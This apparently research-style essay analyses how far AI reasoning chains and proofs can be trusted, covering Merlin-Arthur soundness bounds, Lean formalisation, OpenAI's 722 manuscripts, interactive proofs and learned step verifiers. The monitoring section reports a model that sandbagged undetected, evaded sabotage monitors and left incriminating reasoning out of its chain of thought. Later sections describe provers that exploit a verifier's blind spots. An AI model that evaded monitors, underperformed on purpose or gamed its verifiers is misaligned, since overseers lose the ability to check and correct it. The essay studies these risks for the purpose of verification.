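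Usable information is also an average over one fixed distribution of problems and texts. If Merlin always tells the truth, the word "prime" or "composite" alone gives a full bit of usable information to a reader who has learned to rely on him, much as Arthur learned to rely on patches of sea and sky. An adversary's texts come from a different distribution, where the reader's rule may be useless or harmful. A theorem about chains could use V-information instead of Shannon information in its conclusion, but it would still need soundness against a Morgana to rule out such codes.

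### Right answers, valid steps and actual reasons

People who trust a reasoning chain usually believe that its answer is right, that every step is valid, and that the model reached the answer through these steps. Each of these beliefs needs its own evidence.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a true statement with a faulty proof. The statement is that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the statement.

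Models make such mistakes without anyone planting them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 cases in which an AI judge had reported an error in an AI-written proof. They confirmed 26. The AI then proved all 26 again, and the check found no errors in the new proofs. The statements had been provable all along, so a test that only asked whether they were true would have found nothing wrong. (The three false alarms arose because the judge compared the proofs with a more extensive one and reported a missing case that the statement didn't require.)

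Valid steps guarantee a right answer only if the premises are true. A model that reads a patient's weight as 80 kg when it is 60 kg can calculate the wrong dose even if every step is valid. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) distinguishes truth from support for this reason. Someone with the answer and the permitted evidence can sometimes check whether the evidence entails the answer, but this doesn't establish that the evidence is true. Mathematical problems are unusually well suited to step-by-step checking because most of them state all their premises, so the answer is right if every step is valid.

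A chain can be valid and its answer right even if the model reached the answer another way. Suppose a model's training data included the factors of 8051. The model can recall them and then write 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7), a derivation that played no part in finding the answer. Conversely, a model that makes an error in its third step and carries it through to the answer has used its chain, although the step and the answer are both wrong. Reading the text isn't enough to tell whether a model used its chain. A researcher could change a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

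Published proofs rarely record how anyone found them. In its August 2026 announcement *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI explains that its model first found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model finally wrote each argument in a formal language. The manuscript and the formal proof can both be valid without reproducing the search that led to them.

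Soundness does not depend on this history. In the classifier, Arthur's decision depends on the certificate because he sees nothing else. When he also sees the problem, he might solve it himself and ignore the chain, so the protocol has to make his decision depend on the chain in some other way, for instance by making him abstain unless the chain passes his check.

The theorem supports no comparable conclusion about Merlin. When he sent the column "relationship" in the census experiment, the theorem could establish that this column was informative, but not that Merlin had relied on it. Learning what a model is doing, beyond whether its answer is right, requires other evidence.

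### Whether the text reflects the computation

Developers monitor a model's reasoning chain, usually called its chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. According to the accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"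 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do under instruction. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This is reassuring about how often models mislead in daily use, but it matters less for a soundness guarantee, which has to hold against every prover it covers, including one that is trying to deceive.

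Monitorability is also a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect the computation behind the answer. A monitor can succeed if a single sentence reveals what it is looking for, even if the rest of the chain is misleading. So a high score wouldn't establish that the stated steps produced the answer. A fall in the score, combined with Astra's tendency to omit incriminating information, is more informative because it means readers see less of what would help them.

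The chain of thought might eventually become unreadable. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can apply the same layers of a network repeatedly and so do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they were mainly worried about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps. This would be a serious loss for monitoring. A Merlin-Arthur protocol could still have the model write a separate certificate for the reader, because the protocol never relied on seeing Merlin's reasoning.

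### Formal proofs and prose

In mathematics, Lean can already check every step. People, and now models, write definitions, statements and proofs in its programming language. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs, so the rest of the system doesn't have to be trustworthy. If the code compiles without extra axioms and without the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Unless the kernel has a bug, this is true no matter who wrote the proof or how hard they tried to cheat.

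An unskilled verifier can still check a formal proof. For example, a person who has never studied fluid dynamics can run Lean on a proof about fluids. Producing the formal version used to take the most work, but this is changing. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had supplied accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 research theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

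But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from what the author meant. In the same dataset, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that its creators had translated by hand and reviewed. The audits also found that seven other papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger repository with 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by the same date.

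An announcement can also differ from the formal result it describes. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, and presented the result as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless further properties accompany it. This is one critic's reading, and he doesn't dispute that the code compiles. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the compiled theorem means.

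Even if the formal statement is right, the prose proof beside it may be wrong. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty polynomial proof and asked for a Lean version, the model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound. In another test, the prose proof was correct, but the model formalised a different valid argument. The theorem was still proved, but Lean had not checked the user's proof.

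Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function's output by m + 4 derivatives of its input. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, a weaker claim, because the two versions rely on different infinite sums. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers claim only that the formal proof gives no assurance about these parts of the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

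They also prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem of translating mathematical prose faithfully. Resolving its ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can always solve. This rules out a universal translator that would reduce checking prose to checking Lean code. But the result concerns the worst cases among all possible texts, so reliably translating an ordinary lemma may still be possible.

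When a proof has no formal version, people have to judge the prose. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at ten problems from current research and acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that experts judged about five of these solutions correct. A majority of assessors accepted each of six solutions from a Google DeepMind system, so the verdict on some prose proofs may depend on a vote.

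### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided a much larger test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, but for the others readers had only the finished arguments.

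Many of the results have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a repository figure that about 42% of the main results have one. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The two percentages may use different denominators, since 42% of 372 families would be about 156, which is close to 162. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs could contain errors.

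OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

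Later checks found more mistakes. Liu lists 11 of OpenAI's preprints in which OSVerify, a program that looks for errors in prose proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. One AI agent in the program proposes possible errors and another decides whether they are real. Liu describes OSVerify as one of his group's own systems, so independent confirmation would be valuable. A mistake in a proof also doesn't necessarily make its theorem false.

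The ten results that OpenAI announced in August, all with Lean proofs, have a better record so far. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of them and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result that had survived scrutiny. They relied on these assessments and did not reconstruct all ten proofs themselves. The comparison with October is suggestive at best, because people examine ten prominent results much more closely than 722 manuscripts.

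Correctness was only one of the complaints. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop", and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Such a paper may be valid in every step and still give little usable information to the specialist it is meant to convince. A formal proof can show the specialist that the theorem is true, but it won't necessarily help them follow the argument or use its ideas elsewhere.

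Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (about 2.4%) had been withdrawn or revised. This percentage isn't a soundness error, because it reflects only the problems that somebody had found by then, and some of the revisions concerned citations. Outsiders also can't calculate how often the model fails to solve a problem or produces a convincing but wrong proof, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's unsuccessful attempts. Sutherland has asked the company to release them.

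## How errors build up over many steps

Arthur can judge a whole reasoning chain as a single certificate, or he can check each step and accept the chain only if every step passes. The chain's length affects the two methods differently.

### One verdict on the whole chain

The classifier's precision bound, Theorem 2.11, formally covers a chain only if every step is a selection from the input. Suppose the input is a document of 20 sentences, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and Merlin's chain is a set of sentences from the document. The order of the sentences can't count, because Merlin would be adding it himself.

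Wäldchen and colleagues cap κ at the number of possible certificates in one data point, which grows quickly with the length of the chain. The cap is 20 if Merlin sends one sentence, 190 for two, 15,504 for five and 184,756 for ten. With the error rates from the single-decision example, a completeness error of 0.05 and a soundness error of 0.01, precision is guaranteed to be at least 0.78 when κ is 20, but there is no guarantee when κ is 190.

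κ may be far below the cap for real documents, but some datasets reach it. Wäldchen and colleagues describe one in which the first class is a single all-red image and the second is every image with exactly half its pixels red. With sentences instead of pixels, the first class would contain a single document with all 20 sentences, and the second would contain every document with exactly ten of them. Any ten sentences would then appear together in the only document in the first class and in just one of the 184,756 documents in the second, so κ is 184,756. A lower soundness error could compensate, but it would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even if Morgana never succeeded, an auditor would need some 55 million test documents to establish such a rate with 95% confidence.

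The relative success rate α may also shrink with length. As an illustration, suppose that Morgana does 90% as well as Merlin at each step, that these ratios multiply along the chain, and that κ stays at 1. With the same error rates, the theorem then gives:

| Steps | α | Precision at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.53 |
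| 50 | 0.005 | 0.28 |

The bound is below 0.5, and therefore useless, from 42 steps on. If Morgana did 99% as well as Merlin at each step, the bound would still be 0.93 after 50 steps, so a small difference in skill has a large effect on it.

In practice, α needn't follow this pattern. It would stay high if Morgana found one short chain that convinced Arthur every time, but she might do much worse. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a Morgana who tries certificates at random. If only one of K certificates is convincing, she finds it in n tries with a probability of about n/K. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake.) With 184,756 possible certificates and 1,000 tries, she succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A large number of possible certificates can therefore weaken the bound in two ways, by raising κ and by lowering α.

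### The first faulty step

Checking each step gives a guarantee that doesn't involve κ or α. It concerns the probability that Arthur accepts a wrong answer, not the precision of the certificate, and it allows Merlin to write his own steps. It assumes that valid steps lead to a right answer, which is true when the problem states everything the argument relies on.

On this premise, every chain with a wrong answer contains at least one faulty step. Let T be the number of steps and J the position of the first faulty one. Arthur accepts the chain only if he accepts every step, including step J, so

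P(Arthur accepts a wrong answer) ≤ Σ P(J = t) × P(Arthur accepts step t | J = t)

where the sum runs over all positions t from 1 to T. Suppose Arthur accepts a first faulty step with probability at most e, wherever it lies. Each term is then at most e × P(J = t). The probabilities P(J = t) add up to at most 1, because a chain has only one first faulty step, so the chain soundness error is at most e.

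The upper bound does not depend on the length T, and the argument does not assume that Arthur's errors at different steps are independent. If e is 0.05, the bound is the same for a chain of 2,000 steps as for a chain of 20. Arthur's verdicts on later steps cannot raise the chance that he accepts a faulty chain, because he rejects the whole chain if he rejects any step. He can also judge each step on the assumption that all earlier steps are correct, because this assumption is true at the first faulty step.

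The result is much weaker if e instead bounds the joint probability that the first fault lies at position t and Arthur accepts it. Each of the T terms is then at most e, so their sum is at most T × e, or 0.2 with 200 steps and e = 0.001.

For example, suppose the prover puts a fault into 20% of its chains, at a random one of the 200 steps, and Arthur accepts everything. Someone who inspects step 37 in a thousand chains will find, on average, one fault that Arthur missed. The error rate measured at that step is 0.1%, even though one chain in five has a wrong answer and Arthur has accepted all of them. The relevant number is the share of faulty steps that Arthur accepts, which here is 100%.

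An error rate averaged over faulty steps isn't enough when the prover is adversarial. Suppose Arthur misses one in a thousand arithmetic errors but half of all omitted cases in proofs. A prover that knows this will omit a case, so e is 0.5, even if omitted cases are rare in Arthur's test data. The bound has to hold for every kind of fault the prover can write, at every position and after any preceding text. The next section covers how to obtain a step error rate.

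People sometimes estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying probabilities instead. In Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a programming tutorial, a language model judges a four-step solution to a word problem. It gives the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being correct, each assuming that the earlier steps are correct. Their product is 0.18, although all four steps are right. If the probabilities were well calibrated, their product would be the probability that the whole chain is valid, and it would usually fall as the chain grew longer. This doesn't conflict with the first-fault bound, which concerns how often Arthur accepts a chain with a wrong answer.

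Suppose an honest but careless prover makes a mistake in 1.5% of its steps, independently, and each mistake makes the answer wrong. About 95% of its 200-step chains are then wrong. If Arthur accepts 5% of the wrong chains and 82% of the right ones, about 54% of the chains he accepts are wrong. This share is high because he sees so few right chains, not because his soundness error has changed.

### Rejecting good chains

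Completeness does get worse with length, because Arthur has to accept every step of a valid chain. If he wrongly rejects a valid step with probability 0.001, and his errors are independent, he accepts a valid chain of 200 steps with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82. Without independence, adding up the error probabilities still guarantees at least 0.80. At 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.37 if errors are independent, and adding them up no longer gives any guarantee. To accept 95% of valid 200-step chains with independent errors, he could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 3,900.

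These figures assume that Merlin's chain is valid. In practice he makes mistakes of his own, which lower the chance of success further.

Longer chains can therefore weaken soundness indirectly. Most checkers reject a step only when it looks suspicious enough to cross some threshold. Getting Arthur to accept long chains means raising that threshold, which makes him miss more faults. At a threshold where he still accepts 82% of 200-step chains, e may be much higher than at one suited to five-step chains.

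### Many attempts against one verifier

The first-fault bound covers one chain. If Arthur accepts a wrong chain with probability 0.05 and an adversary makes 50 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To keep that probability at 5%, Arthur would need an error probability of about 0.001 per attempt.

An adversary with a copy of Arthur can test all 50 chains privately and submit only one that passes, so a limit on submissions offers no protection. The same search can happen without malicious intent. A developer performs it by generating 50 solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest, and so does a training process that rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts.

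Having Arthur check each step several times is less effective than it would be if his errors were independent. With independent errors, a fault that passed one check with probability 0.05 would pass three with probability 0.000125. But a neural network usually misjudges a step because of something in the step, such as a theorem it has learned incorrectly or a confident tone, which will still be there at the next check.

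Suppose Arthur always accepts 4% of faulty steps and accepts each of the others about 1% of the time. A single check lets through about 5% of faulty steps. If a step must pass ten checks, the rate falls to about 4%, and more checks won't lower it further. An adversary that finds a faulty step Arthur always accepts will succeed every time. Each extra check also gives Arthur another chance to reject a valid step. Varying the wording of the question or sampling his answers at random only helps if it changes which faults he misses.

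Using several different models may help more, but only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that language model judges are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover could exploit any such bias that the models share.

Repetition worked in the graph protocol because there was no pair of graphs on which the verifier was reliably wrong.

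### How a classical proof survives many rounds

Classical proofs can run for thousands of rounds with a negligible total error. The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. A prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over all inputs made of zeros and ones. With m variables there are 2^m such inputs, too many for the verifier to try when m is large. MIT's lecture notes *The sum-check protocol* explain that the verifier can check the claim in polynomial time if it can obtain the value of g at a point.

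Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁, with all arithmetic modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101). The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the true sum is 5. Suppose the prover claims it is 6.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), in which the first variable is still open. It is really 5X. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum, and 5X would give 5. The prover therefore sends 6X, which gives 0 + 6 = 6.
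2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of X. Since 6 × 7 = 42, the prover must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 42. The true value is 14 + 21 = 35.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, X), which is really 7X + 14. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to 42, so the prover lies again and sends 14X + 14, which gives 14 + 28.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 10. The prover's polynomial gives 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The verifier calculates g(7, 10) = 70 + 14 = 84 for itself and rejects.

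The prover would have escaped detection if the first random number had been 0, because 6X and 5X are equal there and the next claim would have been true. It could have sent a different false polynomial, such as 4X + 1, but that equals 5X only at X = 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 101, so the prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping in each round, and less than 2% in total.

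Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With m variables, degree d in each and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the soundness error is at most m × d / p. This bound grows with the number of rounds, m, but the verifier can offset that by choosing a very large p, which adds little computation. With 1,000 variables, degree 3 and the 19-digit prime 2^61 − 1, the error is at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

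In this protocol, each false claim forces a cheating prover to send another false polynomial, unless it gets lucky, and the verifier can check the last false claim directly. In a written chain, a single false step may be enough to reach a false conclusion, because every later step can follow correctly once Arthur has accepted it.

### IP = PSPACE and round-by-round soundness

Adi Shamir used the same technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE contains IP because a machine with that much memory can work out the best possible prover's moves and calculate how often the verifier would accept. Shamir proved the surprising converse, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

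The proof starts from a logical formula that uses "for every x" and "there is an x", where each variable is true or false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Arithmetisation turns the formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" combines the same two values by the rule for "or". The polynomial agrees with the formula on zeros and ones, but it also has values at the other numbers modulo p, and the verifier draws its random points from these.

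Each "for every" or "there is" can double the degree of the polynomial, and a high degree would give a dishonest prover too many chances to escape detection. The protocol therefore adds rounds that lower the polynomial's degree without changing its values at zero and one. A formula of length n then needs on the order of n² rounds, and choosing each random value from at least n⁴ numbers keeps the total error below about 1/n.

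Cryptographers call the property that protects such a protocol round-by-round soundness. Each possible state of the conversation is either doomed or not. If the original statement is false, the conversation starts in a doomed state. Whatever the prover sends from a doomed state, the verifier's next coin tosses have at most a small probability ε of leading to a state that isn't doomed. The verifier always rejects if the conversation ends in a doomed state. In sum-check, a state is doomed when the claim the prover is currently defending is false, and ε is d/p.

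This property matters most when the prover can retry. The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's random challenges with a cryptographic hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can write the whole proof alone. A cheating prover can then change its message until the hash gives a convenient number, keep that message and start on the next round. According to *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs*, a cheating prover's chance of success can grow from ε to about Q^μ × ε, where μ is the number of challenges and Q is the number of hashes the prover may compute. With ε = 2^−100, four challenges and about a million hashes, that chance rises to about one in a million.

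If the bound of 2^−100 applies to every escape from a doomed state, each of the million hashes succeeds with at most that probability, and the total probability is at most about 2^−80. The exponent then no longer depends on the number of rounds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the computations of commercial language models, uses this kind of analysis because a bound on a single unlucky challenge would not account for the prover's retries in later rounds. Its bound for each sum-check round is the degree divided by the size of the number field, and Lean has checked the proof of this bound.

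The first-fault bound for reasoning chains has a similar form to the sum-check bound, since both need a probability that holds after every possible history. The two bounds get this probability from different sources. In sum-check, it comes from a theorem that two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking a random point will nearly always expose a false claim.

Prose lacks this property, because a wrong proof can match a right one in every sentence but one. If a 200-step chain has one faulty step and Arthur checks 20 steps at random, he has only a 10% chance of checking the faulty one. There is also no obvious way to evaluate an ordinary argument at random points between its sentences, where the effects of a single error would appear throughout.

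### Certifying a game plan

Stephan Wäldchen proposes applying the algebra to decisions in *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, an undated research project sketch. He asks whether a powerful and possibly adversarial AI could convince a human auditor that a plan will work. The auditor can check a mathematical proof by confirming that each step follows a fixed rule. Plans are harder to check because their outcomes involve chance and other agents, the AI may understand the world better than the auditor, and it is unclear how far ahead to look. Wäldchen sets aside the last two difficulties by assuming perfect knowledge of the environment and a fixed time limit.

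The remaining problem resembles a game. A claim that a player can force a win has the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move", and deciding such claims is in general as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Such claims probably don't have short written certificates, but because IP = PSPACE, a verifier can check them by questioning a prover.

Wäldchen connects this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The field's Bellman equation sets the value of a move equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best next move. If the only reward is 1 for a win at the end, every value is 0 or 1, and the best next move wins if one move or another wins. The rule x + y − xy can then replace the maximum over next moves. He notes that games with points along the way also fit if a win is defined as reaching a certain total.

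He proposes training a neural network on simple games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Hex. The network would predict both whether a player can still win and the coefficients of the polynomials that the verifier requests.

The second task is strange because the verifier's random points don't correspond to positions on a board. The arithmetical "or" equals the maximum for real positions, but not for values such as 3 and 5, where the maximum is 5 and the "or" is 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, which is 94 modulo 101. The network would have to get such numbers exactly right, and playing well doesn't train it to compute them. A coefficient that is off by 1 is wrong in this arithmetic, so a network that is right 99.9% of the time might still fail an honest proof with hundreds of rounds.

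Wäldchen acknowledges such problems and lists three possible designs, none of which fully satisfies him. An ordinary network would have to learn polynomial multiplication. A network built only from squaring operations represents polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with its depth. Tensor networks, which can also represent very large polynomials, would depart from the methods that dominate machine learning. He also asks whether the protocol could tolerate occasional mistakes and how to include games of chance. The sketch includes no results. Even if it worked, the verifier would need a formula for the rules of the game, which is rarely available for arguments in ordinary language.

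### Repeated checks by a fallible person

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, keeps ordinary questions and answers and instead asks how much each check is worth. A person reviews one fixed claim by a language model. Each check has two numbers: q, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and c, a lower limit on the probability that they do so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

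r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Every passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below δ, the person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

On a false claim, the score is multiplied by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise falls to zero, so its expected value never rises. It behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair at best. A gambler who starts with 1 coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. This limit holds even if the prover adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. For a true claim, the probability of acceptance is at least the product of c and a over all the rounds needed, where a is a lower limit on the probability that the model gives an adequate answer.

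Neither result assumes that the rounds are independent. But the limits q, c and a must hold after every possible history, and q and c must also hold whatever a dishonest model writes. If a person gets tired, or the model words its answers in a way that makes the check harder, c has to allow for it. The paper points out that an average success rate, taken over people, rounds or tasks, is no evidence for such a limit.

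For some tasks, q follows from the structure of the task. To check a claim that two matrices A and B have the product C, a verifier can draw a random vector t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If the claim is false, the two sides differ with probability at least 1/2. In the paper's example, the aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five checks achieve this, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. Four checks would accept up to 6.5% of false claims, and six would no longer guarantee accepting 90% of true ones. A person who multiplied the matrices in full might accept 6.2% of false claims because of their own errors. This comparison assumes values for how hard each task is. If the full multiplication is half as hard as the paper assumes, it also meets both targets.

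Random checking works much worse for a conference schedule with 100 requirements. If one requirement fails, a random check lands on it with probability 1/100, so a person who works correctly 90% of the time detects the failure with probability 0.009 per check. The score then reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. A true claim would almost never pass that many, since 0.9^332 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Checking each requirement once would be far more sensible. Reasoning chains are closer to the schedule than to the matrices, because a single bad step can be hard to find among many good ones.

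The paper's experiments replace the person with a second language model that follows neither prescribed checks nor the scoring rule. They therefore don't test the theorems, but they do show how unstable a neural verifier's error rate can be. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to be convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

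When Sonnet had not been told to deceive, Haiku accepted 15% of its wrong first answers on the same questions and 32% on a harder exam. On that exam, Haiku accepted only 25% of Sonnet's correct first answers. A value of e measured on the easier questions would have been far too low for the harder ones.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the model revises its answer after a rejection, a new review begins, and the theorems don't limit the total error over many cycles. With a 5% risk in each, 50 independent reviews of false claims could again lead to at least one wrong acceptance 92% of the time.

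One possible remedy is for the person to allow a risk of δ/2 for the first claim, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These risks add up to less than δ however many revisions follow. For δ = 0.05, the threshold for the tenth claim is then 20,480 instead of 20. With the matrix check and no human errors, reaching it takes 15 passed checks instead of five. Trying out false claims in private wouldn't help the model here, because the person draws the random vectors only after the model has committed to a claim.

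## Learning to check steps from examples

The first-fault bound requires a limit e on how often the verifier accepts a first faulty step, whatever the prover wrote before it. For the matrix check, this limit follows from algebra. For arguments in ordinary language, developers usually train a verifier on chains in which someone has marked the first faulty step, then measure its error rate on a test set. Whether this rate holds for new chains depends on where those chains come from.

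### Chains from the same source

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem in learning theory. The verifier takes a problem and a chain up to some step, and outputs "yes" if the last step follows from what comes before it. It checks a whole chain one step at a time, and its first "no" marks the faulty step. The learner has a set H of candidate verifiers, and the main theorems assume that one of them is always right.

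The weakest goal is a simple verifier. Problems and chains come together from one fixed distribution, which includes valid and faulty chains, and the learner sees labelled examples from it. The learned verifier is correct on a chain if it accepts every step of a valid one, or rejects a faulty one exactly at its first faulty step. With probability at least 1 − δ, it should be wrong on at most a share ε of new chains from the same distribution. The number of examples that suffices is

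m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

To prove this, let the learner pick any candidate that makes no mistake on the examples. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε or more of the distribution has probability at most (1 − ε)^m of making no mistake on m independent examples. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them makes no mistake is at most |H| × (1 − ε)^m, which is at most δ for this m. With a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 chains are enough. A thousand times as many candidates would need only about 700 more chains.

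The length of the chains doesn't appear in the formula. If H is infinite, the VC dimension, a measure of H's flexibility, replaces ln |H|, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the maximum chain length.

The error e can be large even when ε is small, because ε is a share of all chains, not just the faulty ones. If only 2% of chains are faulty, a verifier with ε = 1% might accept half of the faulty ones.

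The other is that a neural network belongs to an enormous class. A network with seven billion weights of 16 bits each could be any of 2^(112 billion) verifiers, so the formula gives a sample size of nearly 8 trillion labelled chains. Networks often learn from far fewer examples, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about them. The theorem is more useful for choosing among finished verifiers. With 100 language models as candidates, 760 chains suffice if one of the models is perfect. If none is, the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best of them, and coming within five percentage points takes about 6,600 chains by the argument in the paper's appendix.

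### A prover that reacts to the verdicts

If the verifier rejects a chain at step 12, the prover will naturally replace that step and keep trying until a chain passes. The chain that passes no longer comes from the distribution used to test the verifier. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback may have caused this shift.

Suppose a prover makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and the verifier always catches 99 of them but always misses the last. Its measured error rate on faulty steps is 1%. If the prover resubmits until a chain passes, every fault that gets through is of the missed kind. Training the prover by rewarding accepted chains makes this shift permanent, because the prover gradually learns to make the missed mistake more often and the others less. The verifier's error rate on the prover's faulty steps then climbs towards 100%, even though the verifier hasn't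 changed and its error rate on the old test set would still be 1%.

The developer could label chains from the new prover and retrain the verifier. This would restore the guarantee for that prover, but only until the prover trains again.

### Rejecting every faulty chain

A trustable verifier has to meet a much stronger standard. The problems come from a fixed distribution, but the chains can be anything. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the verifier must reject every faulty chain, however different it is from the chains seen in training.

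To make this learnable, Balcan and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible steps and that a trusted source supplies reference solutions. In the easier version, each training problem comes with all of its correct chains, at most k of them. The learner then needs no labelled mistakes, because it can make its own by following a reference solution part of the way and adding any step that no reference solution contains at that point. Every faulty chain departs from the reference solutions at some step, and the learner has an example of that departure. A candidate verifier that judges all these examples correctly therefore accepts no faulty chain for any training problem. The formula for m is the same, but m now counts problems. The verifier must also accept all the reference solutions.

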